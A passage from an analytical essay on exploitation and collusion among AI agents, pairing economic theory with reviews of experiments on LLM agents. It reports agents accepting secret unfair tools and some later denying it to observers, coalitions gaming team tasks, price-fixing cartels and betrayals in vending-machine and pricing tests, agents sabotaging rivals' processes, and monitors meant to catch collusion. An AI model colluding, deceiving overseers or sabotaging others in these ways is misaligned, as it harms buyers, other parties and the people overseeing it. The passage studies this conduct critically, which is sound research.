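| C leaves with what it owns, which is nothing | 0 | 80 |

All three conditions hold. C would gain 20 by leaving with an equal share of the compute, and A and B would lose 20. They would also lose 20 if C left with nothing, because they can use only 40 of their 60 units. So A and B profit from C's work, and they can do so because they own the compute C needs.

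If A and B split their 100 equally, no agent or pair could do better with the compute it owns, so the division is stable and the usual calculation of the core reveals no problem. Roemer's version of the core changes what a departing coalition may take with it. If each agent could leave with 20 units of compute, each could earn 40 alone. The three have 120 between them, so the only division left in the core is 40 each.

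The third condition separates exploitation from mere inequality. Suppose A and B together own 40 units and produce 80, C owns 5 and produces 10, and C never deals with A or B. An equal division would give each agent 15 units. C would then produce 30, and A and B together would produce 60, so the first two conditions hold. But A and B would lose nothing if C left with its own 5 units, so the third condition fails and they are not exploiting C, even though C is poorer.

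Under the second condition, A and B would not be exploiting C if they owned all 60 units and refused to hire C. They would get 80, the same as if they separated with 40 units. But C would get nothing, and so would be worse off than when they were exploiting C. Robinson made the same point in *Economic Philosophy* (1962), writing that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all. A regulator who banned the wage of 20 and did nothing else might end the exploitation but leave C unhired, with nothing.

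### Is an equal share the right benchmark?

Roemer's test assumes that C has a claim to a third of the compute. This is plausible if A and B found it, inherited it or took it by force, because then nothing they did gives them a better claim than C's. It is less plausible if all three started with the same amount of money and A and B saved theirs to buy compute while C spent its own. The test would still count any payment below 40 as exploitation, so A and B could never earn anything by letting someone else use what they had bought, and would have little reason to buy more than they could use themselves.

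One compromise is to divide equally only what nobody earned. Suppose a public grant paid for 30 of the 60 units, and A and B bought the other 30 with their savings. C could then leave with 10 units and produce 20, exactly what it earns now, so the first condition would fail. So whether the same wage for the same work is exploitative depends on how A and B came to own the compute.

Roemer later argued in *Should Marxists Be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985) that the underlying wrong is an unjust distribution of property, and that exploitation is at best a sign of it. If he is right, C's main complaint is about the rules that gave A and B all the compute, and a higher wage would only partly address it.

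The test also fails where people can produce very little alone. Engineer C would earn nothing alone, whatever equipment they took, so by Roemer's conditions paying C 2 out of 100, or even one cent, is not exploitation. Vrousalis's account handles this case better, because C's dependence is the source of the problem on that account.

It isn't clear what counts as a software agent's own skills. Roemer lets a departing group keep its members' skills because one person cannot take over another's abilities. But a company that runs agent A can often run a second copy. If A and B could put a copy to work on the spare 20 units, they would lose nothing when C left, and the third condition would fail. They would also have no reason to pay C even 20. The loss would fall on C's principal, who is probably the one with a moral claim.

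### A secret tool for two

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tested whether agents would accept an unfair advantage by offering an agent one of two tools to share with one other player. One tool was a secret message channel, and the other gave both players secret strategy hints. In the standard offer, the agent was told that the tool was secret and unfair to everyone else. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

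The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and a player who is shot leaves the game. In Cleanup, players earn points only by collecting apples. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

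Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness but still said that access would be private and exclusive, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. The two models accepted harmless tools with similar descriptions between 0% and 37% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to anything that sounded neutral.

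The researchers then tested four newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 50 trials for each figure:

| Share of offers accepted | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

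An agent that accepts a tool described as unfair has put its own score above the other players' interests. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness when explaining why it had accepted. Accepting a tool that was described neutrally is weaker evidence of a bad motive, because private messages are innocent in many settings and the agent may not have considered who would lose. Its acceptance is still a practical problem, since someone who wants agents to cheat has no reason to describe the tool as unfair.

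The agents that accepted also have a defence. Liar's Bar is a game of deception, and in the standard offer the tool came from the game's designer, so an agent could reasonably have treated it as part of the rules. The researchers reply that most models still accepted when the offer didn't mention the designer. But GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, so the designer's apparent approval mattered to at least one model.

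The agents' later reports give some evidence about motive. The researchers asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so, sometimes telling them that the observer could see only their public report. Claude Sonnet 5 then always denied it, but it also denied accepting fair tools in most such cases, so its denials may have had nothing to do with collusion. The two OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting the secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones, which looks more like hiding something they recognised as wrong. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting either kind.

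One refusal could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97% of the hint offers it accepted, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. Potential victims may be safer in a mixed group than the acceptance rates suggest, provided that would-be colluders keep asking partners that decline.

### Gains without losses, and losses without gains

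The researchers studied the effects of the tools with four much smaller and older models, such as Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. These are average scores per game from three runs of each condition:

| | Pair, before | Pair, after | Other two, before | Other two, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 | 21.89 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
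| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the pair gained a great deal and the other players' scores did not change significantly. In Cleanup, the others lost almost everything and the pair did not gain significantly. The researchers treat the significance tests as exploratory because successive games in a run were not independent.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that both games meet the definition of weak collusion by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which every colluder must gain and every victim must lose. The Liar's Bar results do not clearly support this. To show a loss, the researchers compare the other players' score of 3.06 with an average of 3.89 in runs without tools. But those players were already scoring only 2.99 before the channel opened, so the channel can't have caused the difference. Some of the pair's gain may also have come from better play. They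 challenged nearly 98% of the time before the channel opened and 31% of the time afterwards, and a player loses a point for challenging an honest claim but gains two for letting one pass. The pair often promised not to challenge each other, so protecting the partner's bluffs probably helped too.

The harm in Cleanup is beyond doubt, but it may not be exploitation, because an exploiter normally has to benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by comparing exploitation with abuse. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them and gain nothing, while a hospital that works its interns for long hours at low pay may exploit them. The encyclopedia leaves open whether intending to benefit is enough, as when a sweatshop owner drives his workers as hard as he can and then cannot sell what they made.

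Like that owner, the pairs in Cleanup sought an advantage and gained little from it. But the owner tried to profit from his workers' labour, while the pairs seem mainly to have put the other players out of action. With the hint tool, the others went from cleaning the river in 18% of their actions to almost never cleaning it. The pair would have lost nothing if these players had left, so the case fails Roemer's third condition for exploitation. "Sabotage" is therefore a better word, since an exploiter usually needs the victim to keep producing. It is not a lesser wrong, because the four players' combined score fell by almost half.

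This judgement depends on what counts as a gain. With the hint tool, the pair's average lead over the others grew from 0.16 to 6.55. If a prize went to the players with the most apples, the pair would have gained a lot by ruining their rivals. Three runs are also too few to show that the small rise in the pair's own score was only chance.

Something closer to exploitation happened in Cleanup before the secret channel opened. The two players who would later form the alliance spent 3% of their actions cleaning the river, while the other two spent 31%. The first two also earned more from the orchard, which depended on that cleaning. They may not have planned this. If it was exploitation, then agents can exploit others without a coalition, and perhaps without intending to.

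### Coalitions inside a team

Unlike players in Liar's Bar, who expect to be deceived, members of a team have reason to believe their teammates. *Colosseum* measures how far a subgroup of LLM agents turns a shared task to its own advantage. In one task, agents acting for software engineers choose tickets, or small jobs, that suit the engineers' skills. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. In the third, agents schedule meetings. Each task has a formula for the team's total score and for every agent's part in it.

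An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. The researchers define a coalition's advantage as the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. If each member could have scored 1 point more and each outsider 4 more, the advantage is 3. They separately measure harm to the team as the gap between its total score and the best possible total. A language model also rates the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

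Regret is a good measure of deception, because an outsider who takes a bad ticket on a member's advice while a better one is still free has high regret. But it can miss a coalition that simply takes all the good tickets. If the rules penalise duplicate claims, an outsider who then takes the best remaining ticket has no regret, though they may be just as badly off as the outsider who was deceived.

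In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel without suggesting that they use it against anyone. The coalition advantage was higher with the channel than without it for 11 of 19 models, but chance alone would produce an increase for about half. On average, the advantage rose by 0.31 (margin of error −0.52 to 1.19), so the researchers found no reliable change in what agents did. However, the rating of the agents' messages rose by 0.51, a statistically significant increase.

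The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often don't follow through. Some of the plans in this experiment may also have been innocent. In one published message, an agent claims a task, suggests others to its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which would help the whole team. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did gain a significant advantage in a longer test with 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it because it had shown a large effect before.

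Agents colluded more effectively when told to maximise the pair's joint score, with 15 of the 19 models increasing their advantage. In tests with the model Kimi K2, this instruction worked better than prompts that encouraged deception and manipulation. Kimi agents still often failed to pick the options that were best for them, even when they could choose first.

Control over something the others needed also made a difference. In the hospital task, every department depended on the provisioner for supplies. Coalitions that included the provisioner could serve themselves while keeping the team's total about as good as an honest team's, so a manager who checked only the total would have noticed nothing. Departments that tried this without the provisioner usually did worse for themselves, which fits Vrousalis's emphasis on power. When the researchers told coalitions to damage the result regardless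 of the harm to themselves, those with the provisioner did so and lost points too.

An agent's lost points can represent harm to a person. In the ticket task, an agent that accepts bad advice commits its engineer to work that takes longer or doesn't suit their skills. The engineer never saw the conversation that led to this, and the two agents that arranged it may have acted for colleagues who know nothing about it either.

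In the same study, a monitor read the private channel and reported any collusion to the whole team. Over 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents that had been told to collude, this reduced the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. However, the monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would also have reported two honest teammates who were only trying to avoid doing the same job twice.

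## What keeps a coalition together and what breaks it

Many coalitions fail even without an outside monitor to break them up, because their own members can gain by cheating. When the three sellers in the earlier market form a cartel, each supplies 2 units and earns 12. If one of them secretly supplies 4, the total rises from 6 units to 8 and the margin falls from 6 to 4, so the cheater earns 16 and the other two earn 8 each. If the sellers met only once, each would have this reason to cheat, and no court would enforce their agreement.

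### When cheating doesn't pay

Sellers who meet repeatedly can deter cheating. Suppose all three supply 2 units as long as everyone has done so, but switch permanently to the competitive 3 units if anyone cheats. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. A seller that cheats now earns 16 once and 9 in every later round, instead of 12 every time, so it gains 4 in the first round and loses 3 in each round after that.

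Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on the discount factor d, the value today of 1 received a round later. The future losses are worth 3d + 3d² + 3d³ + ... = 3d/(1 − d), which is at least 4 when d is at least 4/7 (about 0.57). If the sellers care less about the future than that, the cartel collapses. The factor d can also include the chance that there will be another round, so a seller who may soon leave the market can break a cartel just as an impatient one can.

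The threat is believable because a seller whose two rivals are supplying 3 units each earns the most by also supplying 3.

But the sellers can punish cheating only after they detect it. If a cheat can supply 4 units for two rounds before the others find out, the cartel holds only if d is at least 0.76. If it takes them five rounds, d must be at least 0.89. They don't need to know who cheated, since the punishment falls on everyone, but they do need to tell cheating from bad luck. In this market, a drop in the price reveals cheating. Where demand varies, weak demand can also lower the price, so the sellers will sometimes start a price war when nobody cheated or fail to punish someone who did. Published prices help buyers compare sellers, but they can also help a cartel detect cheating.

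The sellers must also not know which meeting will be their last. Nobody can punish cheating in a final round, so everyone cheats in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom reason back that far. In Charness and Yang's contribution game, players cooperated until the last vote on expulsions, then stopped.

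Larger cartels are harder to hold together, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the loss that follows it. In this market, d must be at least 0.53 with two sellers, 0.57 with three, 0.61 with four and 0.64 with five.

### Partners who differ

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a grim-trigger model of two sellers to predict which differences between agents would weaken a price agreement. The researchers tested the predictions with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. The agents set prices repeatedly without knowing the formula for demand. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, and gave two agents unequal data by varying access to the competitor's past prices.

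| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
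| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the enforcement condition. An impatient agent has more reason to cheat, and it also enforces poorly because it doesn't value the future profits that punishment protects. An agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably catch the rival cheating. Keppo and colleagues think this supports the US Justice Department's reasoning in its case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department objected to competitors sharing information.

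The figures for larger groups are harder to explain by enforcement alone. The jump to 36% with three agents may come partly from measuring against the competitive price, which is usually lower when there are more sellers. In the quantity market above, a full cartel raises the margin from 4 to 6 with two sellers and from 3 to 6 with three. The fall from 36% to 3% is also much steeper than the small rise in the required d would suggest. Agents that cannot talk must settle on the same high price before they have anything to enforce, and Keppo and colleagues found that this took longer with each extra agent. With five, it didn't happen within the experiment.

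Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition authorities encourage firms to use different algorithms. This may work where the algorithms differ as much as a language model and a Q-learning program do, but using language models from different companies is a less certain remedy. Lee's market with four companies' models was almost competitive, but in *Institutional AI*, mixed pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI divided their market about as much as matched pairs did. Keppo and colleagues themselves found that a larger model and a smaller one colluded as well as equals, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. A difference between agents seems most likely to protect buyers when it gives one agent a stronger reason to cheat or makes cheating harder to see.

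### Testing whether anyone punishes a cheat

Keppo and colleagues measure collusion by prices. They argue that high prices are what harm customers, and that nobody can yet look inside a language model to find out why it charges them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, think that prices are not enough to show collusion, because agents can reach a cartel's prices even when none of them would punish a cheat. Researchers can test whether agents would do so without looking inside the model.

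In their test, the researchers copy a running market, including the agents' histories and the random numbers that will affect their next choices. In one copy, they force an agent to cut its price for a single round. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the untouched one, the rival has matched the whole cut, and only the cut can have caused the difference.

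Matching part of a rival's price cut is weak evidence of enforcement. A seller that cares only about this round's profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut, because its best price has changed. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it. They checked the test on agents they had told to punish cheats, and it detected the enforcement. It also detected enforcement by Q-learning programs in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, where the programs answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large.

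They used that pricing game and a second market, in which informed traders privately learn what an asset is worth and others buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. Larger orders from informed traders move the price against them, so they could earn an eighth more than they do by competing if they all agreed to order less. In this market, Q-learning programs went 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading. But when the researchers forced one program to order more, its rival did not react, and the larger order was profitable. The programs were trading cautiously because random orders had made some larger orders look unprofitable, so they had stopped trying them. They had not formed a cartel, but an investigator who measured only the volume of trade would probably have reported one.

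Tran and Yu also studied what agents learn from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for profitable choices. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to set prices against different rivals. Then they paired the trained model with a copy of itself. These figures come from the first training run of each kind, with prices on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is the monopoly level:

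| Rival in training | Price when paired with a copy | Share of a 10% cut that the copy followed | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.12 | 0% | yes |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0% | no clear gain or loss |
| A seller that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0% | yes |
| A seller that often undercut it | 1.16 | 100% | no |

The two agents in the last rows charged customers the same price and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The agent trained against a seller that copied it had learned that undercutting would bring its own price down, so it never undercut. But it had never faced a seller that undercut it, and it did not respond when it faced one. The agent trained against an undercutting seller had learned to match every price cut, and two copies of it enforced a cartel without having been taught to.

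An authority might be able to break up the passive pair just by opening the market to one more seller, who could undercut the pair and keep the gains. The pair that matches cuts would be harder to break up, although its enforcement was weak. A price cut of up to 5% was still profitable, and only four of nine training runs produced copies that enforced high prices against a 10% cut. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

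No language model in these experiments learned on its own to start a price war, even though a war would have stopped the cheating seller and been worth the cost. Each of the nine runs produced only 5 to 23 price wars in about 40,000 replies to a cheat, too few to learn from. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one reply out of ten, all four runs learned to use it, but three used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs, after thirty times as much experience.

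These were small models, and more capable ones may find strategies that they missed. Among the language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues likewise found that the same model's high average price earned less profit than a steady cartel would have. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46% of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16% of other models' responses, but those other models did nothing when a rival cheated.

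### Deals over vending machines

Agents agree on a price much more easily when they can talk. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a pricing game among three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

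The second result is weaker evidence of a cartel, because competing sellers of identical goods would also match each other's prices, at close to 10. Matching harms buyers only if it keeps the price well above 10.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply cut their total earnings. Anthropic presents this as a danger of agents that reason alike. Similarity can help agents find a deal, as it may have done in the pricing game, but it also means that if one sees a good moment to cheat, the rest probably will too.

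In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location. In the version that Vending Times describes, the agents competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 that none of them sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting a TechCrunch report).

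The temptation to undercut was greater than in the three-seller market. If every customer bought from the cheapest machine, a seller who undercut by a cent would give up less than 2% of the margin on each bottle and sell three times as many. If competition then drove profit to almost nothing, three such sellers could sustain a cartel only if d were at least about 0.67. Real customers are less sensitive to a cent, but Sol also had to consider how soon its rivals would notice, and it seems to have given this little weight.

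Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These are raw counts, and a model that made more truces had more to break. Opus 5 also noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar deals.

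Other models behaved differently in the same kind of test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers five runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote of one deal that "it's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier Claude models had. Futurism reported that one of those earlier models, Opus 4.6, had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

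GPT-5.5's refusals probably helped buyers more than Sol's betrayal did, because a refusal prevents the agreement, while the betrayal at first saved Sol's customers only one cent on a price that Sol itself had proposed.

### Alliances that nobody has to keep

Agents often keep agreements that nobody can enforce, although Sol broke its word at once. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, ran more than 1,100 games of a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Players can make private deals, such as agreeing to send troops or not to attack each other, and only the other players' reactions stop them from breaking a deal. In 82 of the games, one person played against three AI agents, and the researchers also replayed those starting positions with AI agents only.

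| | People | Mixed group of AI agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations that included a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

People were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the paper's abstract makes this claim about AI agents in general. The other difference, between 65.4% and 70.2%, could easily be chance. Keeping agreements is also different from being honest. Gemini kept the most agreements but deceived its partners more often than the mixed group did, judging by the private reasoning that the agents wrote down. An agent can keep every promise to a partner while hiding that it needs the partner's territory to win.

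When the researchers told agents to deceive where necessary, the agents kept 62.2% of their agreements, down from 70.6%, and won 32.7% of their games, up from 22.2%. Agents told to deal with only one partner kept 77.0% of their agreements. This is what we would expect in repeated play, since a player with one partner has more to lose by betraying it. These agents also seemed to win less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

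O'Neill and colleagues describe a game that only one player can win, so every alliance in it must end in rivalry. In one match, Yellow allied with Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green, but Blue then betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help for several more turns, and then betrayed it to win. A cartel doesn't have to end in rivalry, so its members have more reason to stay loyal.

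Having no partners can be a serious disadvantage even when nobody has to keep a promise. Agents that could neither start negotiations nor receive offers won 12.3% of their games, about half the 25% expected if all four players had equal chances.

### Promises to a harmful coalition

All the players in that game knew the deals were not binding, so they had accepted in advance that deals might be broken. Members of a cartel, by contrast, may have given their word seriously. If one member breaks its word, the partners who trusted it lose money, but the buyers the cartel was overcharging gain. In the three-seller market, a member that wants to leave the agreement can cheat in secret or announce its exit. If it announces its exit, the other two will also compete, because they earn more by competing than by keeping the agreement as a pair.

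| What the member does this round | Its earnings | Each partner's earnings | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Cheats in secret | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| Leaves openly, and all three compete | 9 | 9 | 40.5 |

Leaving openly is better for both partners and buyers than cheating in secret. When a member cheats secretly, the partners lose 8 between them and buyers gain 14. When the member leaves openly, the partners have time to raise their own output, so they get 9 each instead of the 8 each they get under secret cheating, and buyers gain 22.5. Only the member who could have cheated does worse. A cheat therefore cannot defend the secrecy by pointing to the buyers, who would have preferred an announcement.

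The case for breaking the agreement, in one way or another, is strong. People can promise to give up their own interests, but not what they owe to someone else. In most countries, buyers have a legal right not to have competing sellers fix prices. If that right is also a moral one, none of the three sellers was free to promise the others to help violate it, and the partners have no claim to the extra profit.

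The partners would have a good claim to a warning even if the promise counted for nothing, because they reduced their output in reliance on what the other member told them, and taking advantage of that reliance is a separate wrong. The same holds for partners who paid in advance or who joined without understanding what the arrangement would do to others. The promise may still have some force, which the harm to buyers outweighs, but that isn't needed to explain why the partners seem entitled to a warning. If they would destroy the evidence or threaten the person leaving, that person may report them to the authorities first.

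Harm to outsiders does not by itself cancel a promise. When engineers A and B promise to work together without C, C loses a chance to earn more, but C had no right to work with them. If B could leave whenever that would benefit an outsider, nobody could plan a project with B. Two sellers who agree to share a cheaper factory also harm their rival, but their agreement still binds them because the rival has no right to keep its customers.

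A strike is a more difficult case. Workers who agree to strike are withholding supply to raise its price, as cartel members do, and customers may suffer for it. Sellers in a cartel could say that buyers have no more right to their goods than employers have to anyone's labour. The two groups differ in what they could get without combining. Workers who face a single large employer may each have to accept less than a competitive wage, and combining can bring them up to it. The three sellers already earn the competitive margin of 3 and combine to get more. By this reasoning, small suppliers who face one dominant buyer are more like the workers than the cartel, and a supplier who breaks their agreement may wrong the others.

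An agreement that harms outsiders is binding if they have no right against that harm. It may also be only partly binding. For example, surgeons who have promised to strike should generally keep that promise, but they should not leave an emergency patient to die.

If people are released from harmful promises, they may use the harm as an excuse. Sol could have described its price of $2.14 as a service to customers. One way to judge such a claim is to ask whether the agent acted as if it cared about outsiders. An agent that cared about them would not have proposed the price floor, or it would have told the others it was withdrawing and charged a competitive price.

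Outsiders also have a reason to want some agreements kept. In another experiment by Anthropic, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing at first about the others' instructions. They began to sabotage each other, locking accounts and killing each other's processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while with two older models most runs ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to decide. The program's owner is not a party to such a truce but benefits from it. Outsiders can also lose from a truce, as a vending machine's customers do when one ends a price war.

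### Written rules and fines

If members will not leave a harmful coalition on their own, an authority can try to make staying unprofitable. *Institutional AI* compared three ways of governing agents in Lin and colleagues' two-product market. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts included a constitution forbidding collusion and market division, with no penalty for ignoring it. In the third, software monitored the market, published each firm's status and punished violations.

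The monitoring software looked for signs such as each firm concentrating on one product, or one firm dominating the sales of a product. A first violation led to a warning. Later violations led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, a firm was suspended from the market for several rounds. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. The researchers ran each system 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs, and rated the division of the market from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

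| | No rules | Written constitution | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The constitution made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Keppo and colleagues, who also used GPT-5 Mini in some of their tests, found that an instruction to avoid collusion did affect its prices. The difference between the two markets may explain this. An agent can easily recognise that the instruction applies to raising a price, but it may see ending production of an expensive product only as a sensible way to save money.

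The researchers reason that fines will deter collusion if the expected fine is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. A smaller fine can also work, because a cartel must withstand its members' temptation to cheat as well as be profitable. In the three-seller market, each member earns 3 more per round than it would by competing. If d is 0.9 and each member expects to pay a fine in every round in which all three keep to the agreement, any expected fine above 2.3 makes cheating the better choice. An expected fine between 2.3 and 3 therefore breaks up a cartel that would still have been profitable.

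The software in the experiment issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, first doing so around the fifth round on average. Many agents therefore started dividing the market and changed course only after it intervened. Human cartels would probably try harder to hide. The researchers were testing their own system, and they warn that agents might learn to satisfy its fixed thresholds without competing.

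The experiment also leaves open how much buyers gained. Some of the fall in profit is the fines themselves. The rating measures specialisation and dominance, the same two things the software punished, rather than prices. Where each firm can make one product more cheaply, some specialisation saves money, so a rule against it may force firms to produce wastefully. Two firms could also each make equal amounts of both products and hold back output together, in which case their customers would pay monopoly prices but the firms' rating would be 0. The software might have caught such a pair, because it also watched for quantities that stayed too similar for several rounds, but the published ratings would not have shown the harm.

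## Divided loyalties and responsibility for joint harm

In that experiment, the agent that divided the market and the firm that paid the fine were the same player. In real markets, an agent usually acts for a principal who keeps the profits and pays the fines. The agent may also have made promises to other agents, and its decisions affect outsiders. An action that serves one of these parties can wrong another. When many agents cause a harm together, it can also be hard to find anyone who should answer for it.

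### What an agent may do for its owner

Suppose the owners of the three sellers in the earlier market each tell a pricing agent to maximise profit. If the agents form a cartel, each owner earns 12 a round instead of 9, and the buyers' surplus falls by 22.5. An agent that refuses to join costs its owner the extra 3 a round, so the owner might call the refusal disloyal.

An owner would be wrong to complain that a pricing agent refused to break the law, because nobody can authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. A lawyer may defend a client she thinks is guilty, but she may not forge evidence, and the client has no complaint if she refuses. By refusing, the pricing agent may also be doing what its owner really wants, since few people who tell an agent to maximise profit mean that it should break the law.

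A cartel can also be a bad bargain for the owner. According to *AI and collusion* (2026), a guide from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a firm that breaks competition law can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime. Suppose a firm has a turnover of £20 million and its agent's price-fixing adds £100,000 a year to its profit. The cartel would have to go undetected for 20 years before the extra profit covered the largest possible fine. If the agent joins without telling its owner, the owner bears this risk without having agreed to it.

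Language models have often colluded in simulations. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* tested models available in 2025 and had one of them, o3, read the records of each game, including its own, and score them from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of games, o3 in 51% and GPT-4o in 23%. In one game, Grok 4 drew up a rota for the sellers and told another seller to sit out when trading wouldn't be profitable. An agent that obeyed such an order would give up its owner's freedom to compete in return for a rival's promise.

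An agent that realises it is in a cartel could leave, warn its partners, tell its owner or report everyone to the authorities. The CMA encourages reports by offering leniency to firms that come forward and up to £250,000 to people who inform on a cartel. These incentives reward members for betraying partners who have no claim to the extra profit. But it is less clear that a software agent should report its own principal. Two sellers who share a factory can look like a cartel to an agent that sees only part of their dealings, and a false report could seriously harm an innocent owner. Refusing to take part and telling the owner why does much less harm if the agent is mistaken. But this protects buyers only if the owner listens, because otherwise the owner can switch to a more compliant agent.

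### Reviewers who could not check the work

The pricing agent's duties conflict because its owner gains at the buyers' expense. A reviewing agent can face conflicting duties within a single set of instructions. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied such a conflict in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes the study's design and main results in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*.

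Pairs of agents worked through series of ten tasks, such as testing Python code, querying databases and extracting data. After each task, the two agents exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only if it had checked the complete log of its partner's steps. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but messages were limited to 200 characters and exchanges to 1,000, so the agents couldn't send the logs. An agent that followed the rules had to reject all of its partner's work, even though the partner had done 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly.

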